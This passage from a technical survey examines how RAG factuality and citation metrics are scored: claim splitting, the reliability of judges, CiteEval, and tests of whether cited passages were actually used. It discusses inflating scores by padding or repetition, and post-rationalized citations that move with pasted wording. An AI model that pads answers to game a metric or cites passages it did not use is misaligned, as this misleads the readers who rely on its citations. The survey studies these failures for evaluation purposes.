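| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, text from GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, scores 28 points higher than ordinary biographies from Mistral. Core corrects the order, but it can also change scores for text that wasn't written to inflate them. On medical questions, where the researchers used SAFE instead of FActScore, Core lowered the score for ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. They tested whether Core resists manipulation but didn't compare its scores with human judgments, so it is unclear which figure is more accurate.

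Duplicates seem to matter much less when nobody is trying to raise the score. When Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze applied Core to the Russell-based claims, it removed nearly half of them, but the average FActScore fell only from 33.0 to 32.3.

### Whether splitting helps the judge

Splitting text into claims gives partial credit and shows where an error is. The evidence is mixed on whether it also makes verdicts more accurate, as many researchers expected because a short claim should be easier to check. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a small model for checking claims against documents, reports almost no change for GPT-4 and no consistent gain for specialised checkers. Splitting also cost two to four times as much.

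One reason splitting text into claims changes the score is that a judge's errors accumulate when a text passes only if all its claims pass. Suppose a judge correctly accepts 95% of supported claims. If its mistakes are independent, it will accept all four claims in a fully supported sentence only 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

Hu, Long and Wang (2024) compared several splitting methods and judges in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. They combined the verdicts on the parts with a harmonic mean, which is less strict than requiring every part to pass. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing would score 50.

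| Text | Judge | No splitting | VeriScore's splitting | FActScore's splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT responses | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT responses | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

On the Wikipedia claims, splitting could help AlignScore, which was barely better than guessing, but it made the much stronger MiniCheck worse. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting makes each check easier but adds noise, and that easier checks help a strong judge too little to offset the noise.

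They sort the splitting errors into four types: missing context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changed meaning. FActScore's method tends to split too much. VeriScore's tends to omit information, such as a statement that the Su-57 fighter's success would depend on its combat performance. A language model can repair many of these errors. When one reviewed and revised FActScore's claims, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT responses rose from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above its score without splitting.

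The best size for a claim may also depend on the judge. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some judges do not perform best on claims as small as FActScore's, and trained a program to choose a size that suits the judge. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also trained the splitter to improve the final verdicts. One remaining error was leaving compound statements whole, which led the judge to accept some that the evidence only partly supported.

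Evidence matters as well as claim size. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) studied complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. Annotators labelled each part of a rumour as true, false or unverified and marked the evidence for that label. The researchers then asked the model Qwen3-14B whether the whole rumour was true.

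| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour, all the evidence | 56.4 |
| Parts with human labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.7 |
| Parts with human labels, matched evidence for each | 62.7 |
| Parts without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.1 |
| Parts without labels, matched evidence for each | 54.9 |

Splitting gave a clear gain only when the model received both the matched evidence and the correct human labels. With matched evidence alone, the model did slightly worse on the split rumour than on the whole one. On a larger collection of fact-checks without human labels for the parts, splitting lowered F1 from 75.5 to 68.8. A real system has neither human labels nor hand-matched evidence, so the 62.7 is closer to an upper limit than to the score such a system would get.

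Splitting may be more useful when the system still has to find its evidence. In *QuanTemp* (2024), breaking claims about numbers into questions improved verification, especially when the evidence conflicted. The researchers attribute this to better retrieval for partly correct claims.

Most of these experiments test a single verdict on a whole text. FActScore and RAGChecker instead report the share of claims that pass. Poor results from combining claim verdicts into one are therefore a reason to check short texts without splitting them, but they do not show that a claim-level score is wrong.

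### TriQua

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) is designed to keep claims small without losing their context. It writes a simple fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, as RefChecker does. For a complex fact, it adds qualifiers such as a time, place or condition.

VeriScore treats the statement "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million ..." as one claim, so a wrong year would reduce its score to 0. TriQua splits it into a triplet for the population and two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. The judge gets all three parts together but marks which of them is wrong. If only the year is wrong, the score is 2/3.

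TriQua also counts repeated units only once. From a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for Corinthians, where he won two trophies, it may extract two facts about the trophies, each with the club as a qualifier. Counting the repeated qualifier once leaves three units instead of four.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores with human FActScores for 157 ChatGPT biographies. Across five language models, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 points, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 to 10.1 for RefChecker. With the largest Qwen model, the average difference was 8.2 points. It rose to 9.2 when each fact had to pass or fail as a whole, but only to 8.5 when duplicates stayed in, so partial credit reduced the difference more than removing duplicates did. The human scores also count small separate facts, which favours a method that counts in a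 similar way.

Checking the whole claim worked best on short claims with the evidence already supplied. With the largest Qwen model, F1 was 86.2 without splitting, 85.9 with TriQua, 83.6 with VeriScore and 81.1 with RefChecker. With a smaller Qwen model, TriQua scored about four points lower than the unsplit version. TriQua rejected too many supported claims because it failed the whole claim if any part was rejected.

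### Sentences and marked spans

ALCE avoids these problems by checking whole sentences. It needs no language model to extract claims, so nothing is lost or invented at that step, and two researchers with the same response will nearly always count the same sentences. Words also keep the context of their sentence, although a sentence that begins with "he" is still unclear on its own. However, partly supported sentences get no credit.

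RAGTruth's marked spans need no extractor, and they show a reader which words to distrust. But people disagree about where a span begins and ends, and RAGTruth's annotators agreed less often on spans than on whole responses. Akhter and colleagues saw a similar pattern when annotators marked evidence instead of errors. Their annotators mostly agreed on whether a claim was true, but the passages they chose as justification only partly overlapped.

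A model can improve its score under either unit by padding its answer. If the Harlow Bridge response also included the sentence "The Harlow Bridge is a bridge" with a citation to passage 1, ALCE's citation recall would rise from 2/3 to 3/4. The two hallucinated spans would remain, but their density would fall from 8 to about 6.5 per hundred words.

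## How reliably a judge can tell support from non-support

ALCE, FActScore and RAGChecker all depend on a judge's verdicts, and their developers tested those judges mostly on data they collected themselves. Anyone applying the measures to other questions and documents needs to know whether a judge that did well in those tests will also do well on the new material.

### Eight scorers on four datasets

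Ding and colleagues tested eight automatic scorers, programs that give a numerical score for how well a claim matches its evidence. The simplest measures how many words the two texts share. Two others represent each text as a single vector and compare the vectors, and a fourth combines word overlap with one of these vector comparisons. BERTScore uses vectors for individual words to measure how closely the words of one text resemble those of the other.

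The last three scorers, all trained on labelled examples, are an entailment model trained on MNLI (a general collection of sentence pairs), another trained on FEVER (a fact-checking dataset), and the claim checker MiniCheck.

The claims and human labels come from *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which combines seven earlier datasets. Ding and colleagues used 1,610 claims from four of those datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. The table gives each scorer's AUROC for separating the two groups (0.5 is guessing). The last column is for a prompted language model, which Ding and colleagues ran on a sample of 120 claims per dataset.

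| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | MNLI model | FEVER model | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (AI search engines) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA (specialists' questions) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

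The MNLI model is the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but barely better than guessing on LFQA, where BERTScore does best. A developer who validated the MNLI model on short claims and then used it on long answers would get nearly random verdicts.

The 0.53 is one model's score and is not typical of entailment models. The FEVER model scored 0.72 on the same LFQA claims. Li and colleagues had earlier tested an 11-billion-parameter entailment model from the same family as ALCE's judge. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, was 85.2 on AttributedQA and 80.4 on LFQA, the best result on both among the models they had not trained for the task. But it scored only 68.5 on Stanford-GenSearch and 54.5 on ExpertQA, so the performance of ALCE's judge probably varies a great deal between datasets too.

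Long evidence may partly explain the MNLI model's failure. The evidence for an LFQA claim averages 321 words, compared with 103 for AttributedQA, and the model may be unable to combine information from many sentences. But length isn't the full explanation, since doubling the amount of text the model could read made no difference. When Ding and colleagues compared only claims with evidence of similar length, its AUROC was still 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA. On HAGRID, a separate dataset of long answers with short quoted evidence, the MNLI model was again the best scorer, at 0.80. Answer length alone is therefore not enough to predict which judge will fail.

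### Choosing a judge from results on other data

MiniCheck was the most consistent of the eight. It scored within 0.06 of the best on all four datasets, though it came first on none. Ding and colleagues repeated the test on eight other datasets, with 7,336 claims. MiniCheck came first on four and was within 0.10 of the best on the rest. The MNLI model's scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.95.

Choosing the scorer with the best average on other datasets worked worse than using the MNLI model everywhere. Suppose a developer has labels for three of the four datasets, picks the scorer with the highest average on them, and uses it on the fourth. If the fourth is AttributedQA, the developer picks BERTScore, which scores 0.69 there, compared with 0.90 for the MNLI model. Averaged over the four possible choices of the fourth dataset, this rule scored 0.17 below the best scorer for each. The MNLI model scored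 only 0.11 below, despite its failure on LFQA.

Claude Opus 4.8 avoided such failures. It was far ahead on ExpertQA, where none of the eight scorers exceeded 0.62, but behind BERTScore on LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch. It cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers and can give different scores for the same claim. It also returned no usable score for 15% of the claims, so its results are too high if those claims were unusually hard. Giving each of them a neutral score of 0.5 lowered its AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03, but this doesn't rule out inflated results.

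Agreement between two language models is not a substitute for human labels either. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 of the claims. The models' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with the human labels.

### Missed details and doubtful labels

Li and colleagues read 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes to see why judges fail. In about two thirds, the model had overlooked a detail or drawn the wrong inference. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that a man had become a traitor, although the passage described him as a party leader who had fallen out of favour with the regime.

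Prompting GPT-3.5 to check every detail helped little. It mostly made the model stricter, so it accepted fewer unsupported claims but rejected more supported ones. Training helped more. A 770-million-parameter model trained on about 13,000 labelled claims averaged 73.8 on the four datasets in the table, slightly above the 73.3 of GPT-4, which reasoned step by step but did not have this training. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger.

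Another 27% of the mistakes arose because the annotators and the model had different information. The annotators had often seen the whole web page and the earlier sentences of the answer, while the model received only a short extract. Some of the verdicts counted as mistakes may therefore be reasonable for the text the model was given. This difference in information could also lower every scorer's results on ExpertQA.

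An example from Li and colleagues shows how hard such cases are to settle. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the extract, by 2026 Ireland will not have played in "the finals" since a campaign 24 years earlier. The annotators accepted the claim, GPT-3.5 rejected it, and Li and colleagues consider the extract insufficient. The extract never names the World Cup, but 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so the annotators' label is defensible.

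### Human and automatic judges at TREC

Ding and colleagues studied single verdicts and did not test whether a poor judge would rank RAG systems in the wrong order. The TREC evaluations provide evidence on both single verdicts and rankings. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. Both judged whether the first passage a sentence cited gave it full, partial or no support.

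The assessors judged 22 of the questions without seeing GPT-4o's label. For the other 14, they saw the label and could change it. The kappa values below are calculated from the published counts.

| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label from both judges | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Assessors: full / partial / no support | 41% / 25% / 35% | 44% / 26% / 31% |
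| GPT-4o: full / partial / no support | 46% / 36% / 18% | 49% / 32% / 19% |

The higher agreement in the second column doesn't show that the labels were better. People who see a suggested label tend to accept it unless it is plainly wrong, and the two groups of questions may also have differed in difficulty.

GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors, who chose "no support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o when they worked from scratch. To check who was right, Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disagreements afresh. In the first group, this person chose GPT-4o's label in 51% of cases, the assessor's label in 31%, and the remaining label in 18%. In the second group, the shares were 52%, 37% and 11%.

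Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that language models can be a reliable alternative to human assessors. The result favours GPT-4o over the assessors, but the new judge still disagreed with GPT-4o's label about half the time. The new judge was also lenient, finding full support in half of the cases, and a lenient person will tend to agree with the more generous of two judges, whichever is more accurate. A second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more, but that may only mean that language models make similar mistakes.

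Thakur and colleagues also examined the errors. Some assessors missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others found full support where there was none, perhaps because they already knew the fact. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, or labeled a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme.

Despite these disagreements, the two kinds of judge ranked the systems similarly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, was above 0.79 in both conditions. At 0.79, the judges agree on the order of about nine in ten pairs of systems. With 45 systems, many pairs probably have scores far enough apart to be easy to order, so the one in ten pairs they order differently are likely systems with similar scores.

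The 2025 track repeated the comparison with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* reports strong agreement between the model's and the assessors' rankings of systems, but much more scatter in the scores for individual questions. ALCE's validation also found closer agreement on average scores than on individual verdicts.

### Partial support

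A judge that can answer only yes or no must count a partly supported sentence as either supported or unsupported, and this choice can change a score a great deal. In the TREC judgments made from scratch, counting partial support as support raises the share of supported sentences from 41% to 65% among those with a judged citation.

*A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested how well automatic scorers distinguish full, partial and no support. It used 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from Nelson Liu and colleagues' 2023 study of AI search engines. People had labelled 6,616 of the pairs as full support, 1,445 as partial and 4,620 as none.

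In one example, an answer states that the most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island, which lies in the Southern Ocean off the coast of Tasmania. The cited page supports the claim about humidity but not the one about location. Three scorers gave inconsistent results for this answer and page.

Most cited pages were too long for the scorers, so Zhang and colleagues cut them into pieces of up to 150 words and labelled each piece by its overlap with the evidence the annotators had picked out. The table gives AUROC for each pair of levels.

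| Scorer | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS (11-billion-parameter entailment model) | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| AlignScore (trained on several related tasks) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| FactCC (trained on artificial errors) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Every scorer did best when it only had to separate full support from none. How much the other columns matter depends on how much support the rule requires. ALCE requires full support, so its judge has to distinguish full from partial support. AutoAIS, which is the same type of model, rates a partly supported statement above a fully supported one about 18% of the time. A rule that accepts partial support needs a judge that can distinguish partial support from none, and BERTScore does better at this. A passage that supports half of a sentence usually shares many words with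 it, which probably helps BERTScore detect that the passage is relevant but not that a detail is missing.

Giving the judge a third label doesn't solve the problem. In the TREC judgments made from scratch, the assessors agreed with 76% of GPT-4o's "no support" labels and 66% of its "full support" labels, but only 33% of its "partial support" labels. Splitting sentences into claims removes many cases of partial support, but introduces the splitting errors described earlier.

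### CiteEval's case against testing support alone

Even a perfect judge of support would miss some faults in citations. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that support is a poor proxy for citation quality because the judge is given only the sentence and the passages it cites. In their example, a user asks about Newton's first law, and the answer cites a science-fiction film script for inertia. The script supports the sentence, so the citation passes. A judge given all the retrieved passages could tell that a physics book was available.

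The opposite error is also possible, because a strict support test gives no credit for a citation that supports only half of a sentence, even if no retrieved passage supports the rest.

ALCE also requires a citation for sentences that need none. These may repeat the user's question, say that the documents contain no answer, or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences. For example, an answer might subtract the calories in an Oreo's filling from the total to get the calories in the biscuit alone. A judge has to see the question and the rest of the answer to recognise such sentences.

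### CiteBench

Xu and colleagues collected human ratings by this broader standard in a dataset called CiteBench. Four language models answered 300 questions, each with ten retrieved passages, which gave 1,200 responses. Three people independently annotated every response in three steps:

1. They decided where each sentence came from. Retrieved passages accounted for 87.0% of sentences, earlier parts of the response for 9.3%, the model's own knowledge for 3.1%, and the user's question for 0.6%.
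2. For sentences based on the passages, they marked which citations they would delete or add, and why.
3. They rated the citations of each of those sentences from 1 to 5. The top rating went to 62% of them.

Agreement on the ratings was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. Like Cohen's kappa, this measure corrects for chance agreement.

In the automatic version, CiteEval-Auto, GPT-4o follows much the same steps. CiteEval-Auto combines GPT-4o's rating with a second rating, calculated from the suggested edits using penalties fitted to human ratings. Adding a missing citation carries a larger penalty than deleting an unnecessary one. The table gives each measure's Pearson correlation with the human ratings on 1,000 test responses. LQAC is a support test that uses GPT-4o and allows for partial support.

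| Measure | Judge | Single sentences | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall, as in ALCE | Entailment model | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| LQAC recall | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CiteEval-Auto | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.67 |

CiteEval-Auto is clearly closest to the human ratings, but LQAC, which tests only support, achieves more than half of CiteEval-Auto's improvement over ALCE's recall. Part of LQAC's improvement comes from giving full marks to sentences that need no citation, and the rest probably comes from its stronger judge and its credit for partial support. A team that uses ALCE's recall could therefore get much of the benefit without adopting all of CiteEval.

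The comparison's design also favours CiteEval-Auto. The people who rated the citations followed CiteEval's guidelines, and GPT-4o received similar guidelines in its prompt. The results show that CiteEval-Auto reproduces this standard well, but not that it is better at judging support, which ALCE's recall is meant to measure.

### Reasons to keep the simpler test

CiteBench suggests that support is the largest part of citation quality. Annotators left 67.8% of citations unchanged. Two failures of support, missing evidence and misleading citations, accounted for 11.3% and 6.9% of their decisions. More credible or helpful sources accounted for 9.4%, and redundant citations for 4.5%.

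A support test is also easier to interpret. Under CiteEval's guidelines, a rating of 4 can mean that a sentence lacks a relevant citation or that it has an unnecessary one. A reader who wants to verify the sentence will care much more about the first fault. If a developer reports support separately, a change in that score can only mean that support has changed.

AI search engines usually show users only the pages they cite, so an independent tester can't know which better sources the system left out. For this situation, Xu and colleagues provide a second version of their score that ignores sentences without citations. Its correlation with human ratings is lower than the first version's, at 0.47 for single sentences, but still above LQAC's 0.33.

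More context can also mislead a judge. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question as well as the claim and evidence, its accuracy did not improve. It sometimes rejected a supported claim because the evidence did not answer the question, confusing support with usefulness. CiteEval-Auto's results suggest that a stronger model with detailed instructions can use the extra context, but developers should check this before relying on it.

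The broader test is worth the extra effort when a developer controls the whole system and wants to improve how it chooses sources. The support test is enough for checking whether readers can verify an answer through its citations.

### Testing a judge before using it

Ding and colleagues recommend comparing judges on human-labelled claims from the data where the developer will use them, then reporting the chosen judge with its uncertainty and any claims it failed to score. In practice, this could work as follows:

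1. **Define support.** Write down what counts as support and whether partial support passes.
2. **Label a sample.** Draw claims and evidence from the system's real answers, and have two people label them independently. They should see exactly the text that the judge will see, and no model's labels. Li and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 per label, which would make 200 claims with two labels each cost about $400.
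3. **Compare several judges.** Include an inexpensive one such as MiniCheck or BERTScore. A small sample can expose a bad judge but not separate two good ones. With LFQA's 168 claims, the gap of 0.38 between BERTScore and the MNLI model was clear, while the gap of 0.06 between BERTScore and MiniCheck could have been due to chance.
4. **Set the cut-off.** AUROC needs no threshold, but a yes-or-no verdict does. Choose it on one part of the sample and measure accuracy on the rest.
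5. **Check rankings separately.** If the aim is to compare systems, label answers from at least two of them and see whether the judge puts them in the same order as people do.
6. **Report the judge with the score.** Give its name and version, the prompt, the cut-off, its agreement with the human labels and the share of claims it failed to score. Repeat the test if the model behind the judge changes.

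## Whether the cited passage was actually used

A cited passage can support a claim that the model did not take from it. To find out whether the model used the passage, an experimenter has to change the passages and see whether the answer or its citations change too.

### Correct citations and causally faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also affected what the model wrote. "Causally faithful" is a clearer name for this stricter property.

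One way of failing it is what they call post-rationalization, in which the model answers from memory and then looks for a passage to cite, perhaps just by matching words. In their example about Germany's capital, matching words could lead the model to cite a passage about Berlin's nightlife, a mistake that a support check would catch. Systems that write the whole answer before searching for sources cannot produce causally faithful citations, because the model had not seen the passages when it wrote.

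Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative source supports a statement, and a contributive source helped cause it. The same passages corroborate a sentence whichever model wrote it, but contribution has to be measured for each model separately. They define contribution for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the source. In an appendix, they extend the idea to text in the prompt, by comparing the original prompt with the same prompt without the source.

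A passage can also contribute to a claim without supporting it. In RAGTruth's ultrasound example, the wrong weeks in the model's output probably came from the passage it misread.

### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents and cite them:

1. The model answered real users' questions from five passages each, attaching citations to short phrases.
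2. The researchers pasted a cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

The pasted phrase alone contains no information about the question, so a model that cites the text it used has no reason to cite the altered passage. Command R+ cited it in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 55% when the model had already cited the passage for something else, and 57% when the model had identified the passage as relevant but not cited it. These percentages cover only the cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which were 63% to 70% of the total.

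The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as a finding about current RAG systems. The figure is how often one model, Command R+, cited passages that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, not a rate for ordinary citations or for RAG systems in general. The model could also cite several passages for one phrase, so it may sometimes have kept the original citation and added another.

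Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

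Altering passages the model had not cited moved the citation for 14.0% of sentences on Natural Questions, the dataset that Wallat and colleagues used. The rates were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, but only 2.9% on RAGTruth's questions, so the rate on one dataset is a poor guide to the rate on another.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control, the same prompt without the pasted words. It matters most for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. The model cites these passages 100% of the time in the control, because Khan and Bhuyan chose them for being cited. If any citation of the altered passage counts, the 79% to 90% rate with the pasted words is therefore not evidence that those words attracted the citation. Counting only citations on the sentence in question gives an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues' 55% has no such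 control.

Rewarding a model for correct answers does not seem to fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning with rewards based mainly on the final answer. None moved its citations detectably less often than the original model, and one moved them slightly more often on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages, so the results don't show how the agents cite when they run their own searches.

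These tests show that citations can follow wording, but not that the answers came from memory, since the model may have read the answer in the original passage and then cited the wrong one. A careful support check should also reject many of the new citations. For example, the cartoon summary, even with the added words, does not say that Ledger was in *The Dark Knight*. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer only from the passages may be following instructions when it cites the altered passage, because the words are in it. They did not check by hand how often this applies.

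### The decision to cite inside one model

Van Dort and Heuss (*How Do LLMs Cite?*, 2026) looked for the cause in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the numbers the model computes for each word at each layer. They ran each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that answered it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured, after each copy, whether the model became more likely to open a citation after its answer or to end the sentence.

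Many components contributed to the decision to cite. Disrupting a single one could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but none could produce it alone. A match between names was an important early signal. The word "Uganda" in the question is the same in both runs, yet copying its activations from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. The activations at the answer word were not among the most decisive, although van Dort and Heuss would have expected them to be if the model cited the document because it had found the answer there.

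Strengthening the components that promoted citing by a factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. This suggests that citing and answering are at least partly separate processes.

The evidence that the model relies on a shallow match is weaker. A shared name was enough here to tell the relevant document from the irrelevant one, so the model had little need to use anything else. A harder test would include a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital. Van Dort and Heuss also studied only one model, mostly with one document at a time, and did not trace how it produced its answers, so they can't say how often it cited a document it had not used.

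### Replacing a value and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the answer itself rather than the citation. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask a question with the retrieved passages in the prompt, and find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
2. Replace that number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles. Skip the case if the question contains the number.
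3. Ask the question again.
4. If the answer gives the false number, the model took it from the passages. If it gives the original number, the model used its memory. If it gives neither, discard the case.

When the year in the passages for a question about the first iPhone was changed to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple had released the phone on June 29, 1967. But when the starting year of the Seljuk Empire was changed to 1866 in the passages for another question, the model still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages.

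They used 800 questions from ASQA, one of ALCE's datasets, with five passages each. After the discards, 417 to 498 decided cases remained for each of the six models.

| Model | Decided cases answered from memory | Remembered claims with a citation | Claims read from passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% (1 of 6) | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
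| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Larger Qwen models used their memory more often, though the differences between the three largest could be due to chance. Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

The models cited passages about as often for claims that came from their training as for claims that came from the retrieved text, so a citation does not indicate that the model used any passage.

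The labels apply only to the number, not to the whole sentence. For example, one question asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The researchers changed the film's year from 1977 to 1952, and the model replied that Jerry Reed played the part in the 1977 film, citing three passages. That case counts as memory because of the year, but the model may have read the actor's name in the cited passages.

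### How the edit affects the rate

The rate also depends on how far the researchers moved the year:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used in the first table) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, so Abbas and colleagues say the test partly measures resistance to contrary evidence. The smallest change is the fairest test of where the answer came from, and it roughly halves the rate for the 7B model.

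Changing only the number can also make a passage incoherent, because the rest of the text still describes the original period. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which such swaps made the text look implausible, but models followed fluently written contrary passages 96% of the time. Rewriting the whole passage might therefore lower the rates further.

An earlier version of the test had a more serious flaw, because it changed the text of the passages but not their titles. If the text of a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" now gave the year as 2029, a model could still take 2016 from the title, and the test would count that answer as memory. Correcting the titles and dropping questions that contained the answer cut the rate of answers counted as memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Any other clue to the original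 value, such as a date from which the model can calculate it, would also inflate the rate.

The prompt also affected how often Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory. The model did so in 5.4% of cases when the prompt had no worked examples of cited answers, and in 12.6% when it had four. The number of passages made no detectable difference.

In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, Qwen2.5-14B answered with the false value but included the true one and a warning that the source looked wrong. The test was not designed for such responses, and Abbas and colleagues count them as answers from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

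All six models are small by current standards. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested frontier models on documents that contradict what they know. On all but one of the datasets, the models followed the document in most cases. GPT and Claude kept to their own knowledge more often than the others, while Gemini behaved more like the open models. These differences fit the pattern of larger models relying more on memory, but they also show that the developer matters.

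### Whether support checks can detect remembered claims

Abbas and colleagues conclude that support checks inherently cannot detect remembered claims, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. However, their experiment tests a different situation from the one their argument describes.

The argument holds for unedited passages. If the model remembers that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cites a passage that gives the same year, the passage supports the claim by definition. A support check should therefore accept the claim, and a better judge would accept it too. RAGChecker's self-knowledge metric misses the claim because it counts only claims that the passages do not support.

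The experiment used passages edited to remove the original value. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims made from memory cited a passage containing the claimed value, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims that the model took from the passages. A working support check would have rejected the claims made from memory and accepted nearly all the others. Even a simple search of the cited passages for the claimed value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

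The entailment model had an AUROC of 0.53, about the same as guessing. It gave the remembered claims a higher average score (0.33) than the claims that came from the passages (0.21). Three other entailment models did little better. The fault is in the judges, similar failures have been seen on other data, and a better judge could correct it. The low average for claims from the passages suggests the first model was poor at recognising support on this material in general. Abbas and colleagues did not report results for ALCE's much larger entailment model or for a prompted language model.

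The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the structural argument, but the argument is sound without it. No support check can identify a claim the model wrote from memory if the passages agree with it, though a good check can catch one that the passages contradict or omit.

### Measuring a passage's influence

Another approach is to remove a passage and see how much less likely the original answer becomes. For an answer R and a passage d:

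influence of d = log P(R | all passages) − log P(R | all passages except d)

*The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) uses a version of this measure for AI search, averaged over the words of the answer. Each document keeps its label when another is removed, so renumbering the citations isn't mistaken for a loss of evidence.

Testing every passage or sentence separately is slow. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many at once:

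1. Split the text in the prompt into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them and calculate how likely the model now is to write the original statement. Repeat with other selections.
3. Fit a simple model that predicts this likelihood from which sentences were present. It gives each sentence a weight and is designed to set most weights to zero.
4. Use each weight as that sentence's influence score.

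In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. Removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest reduced the model's likelihood of generating the original statement at least as much as removing those chosen by competing methods, including ones based on similarity of meaning and on the model's attention weights.

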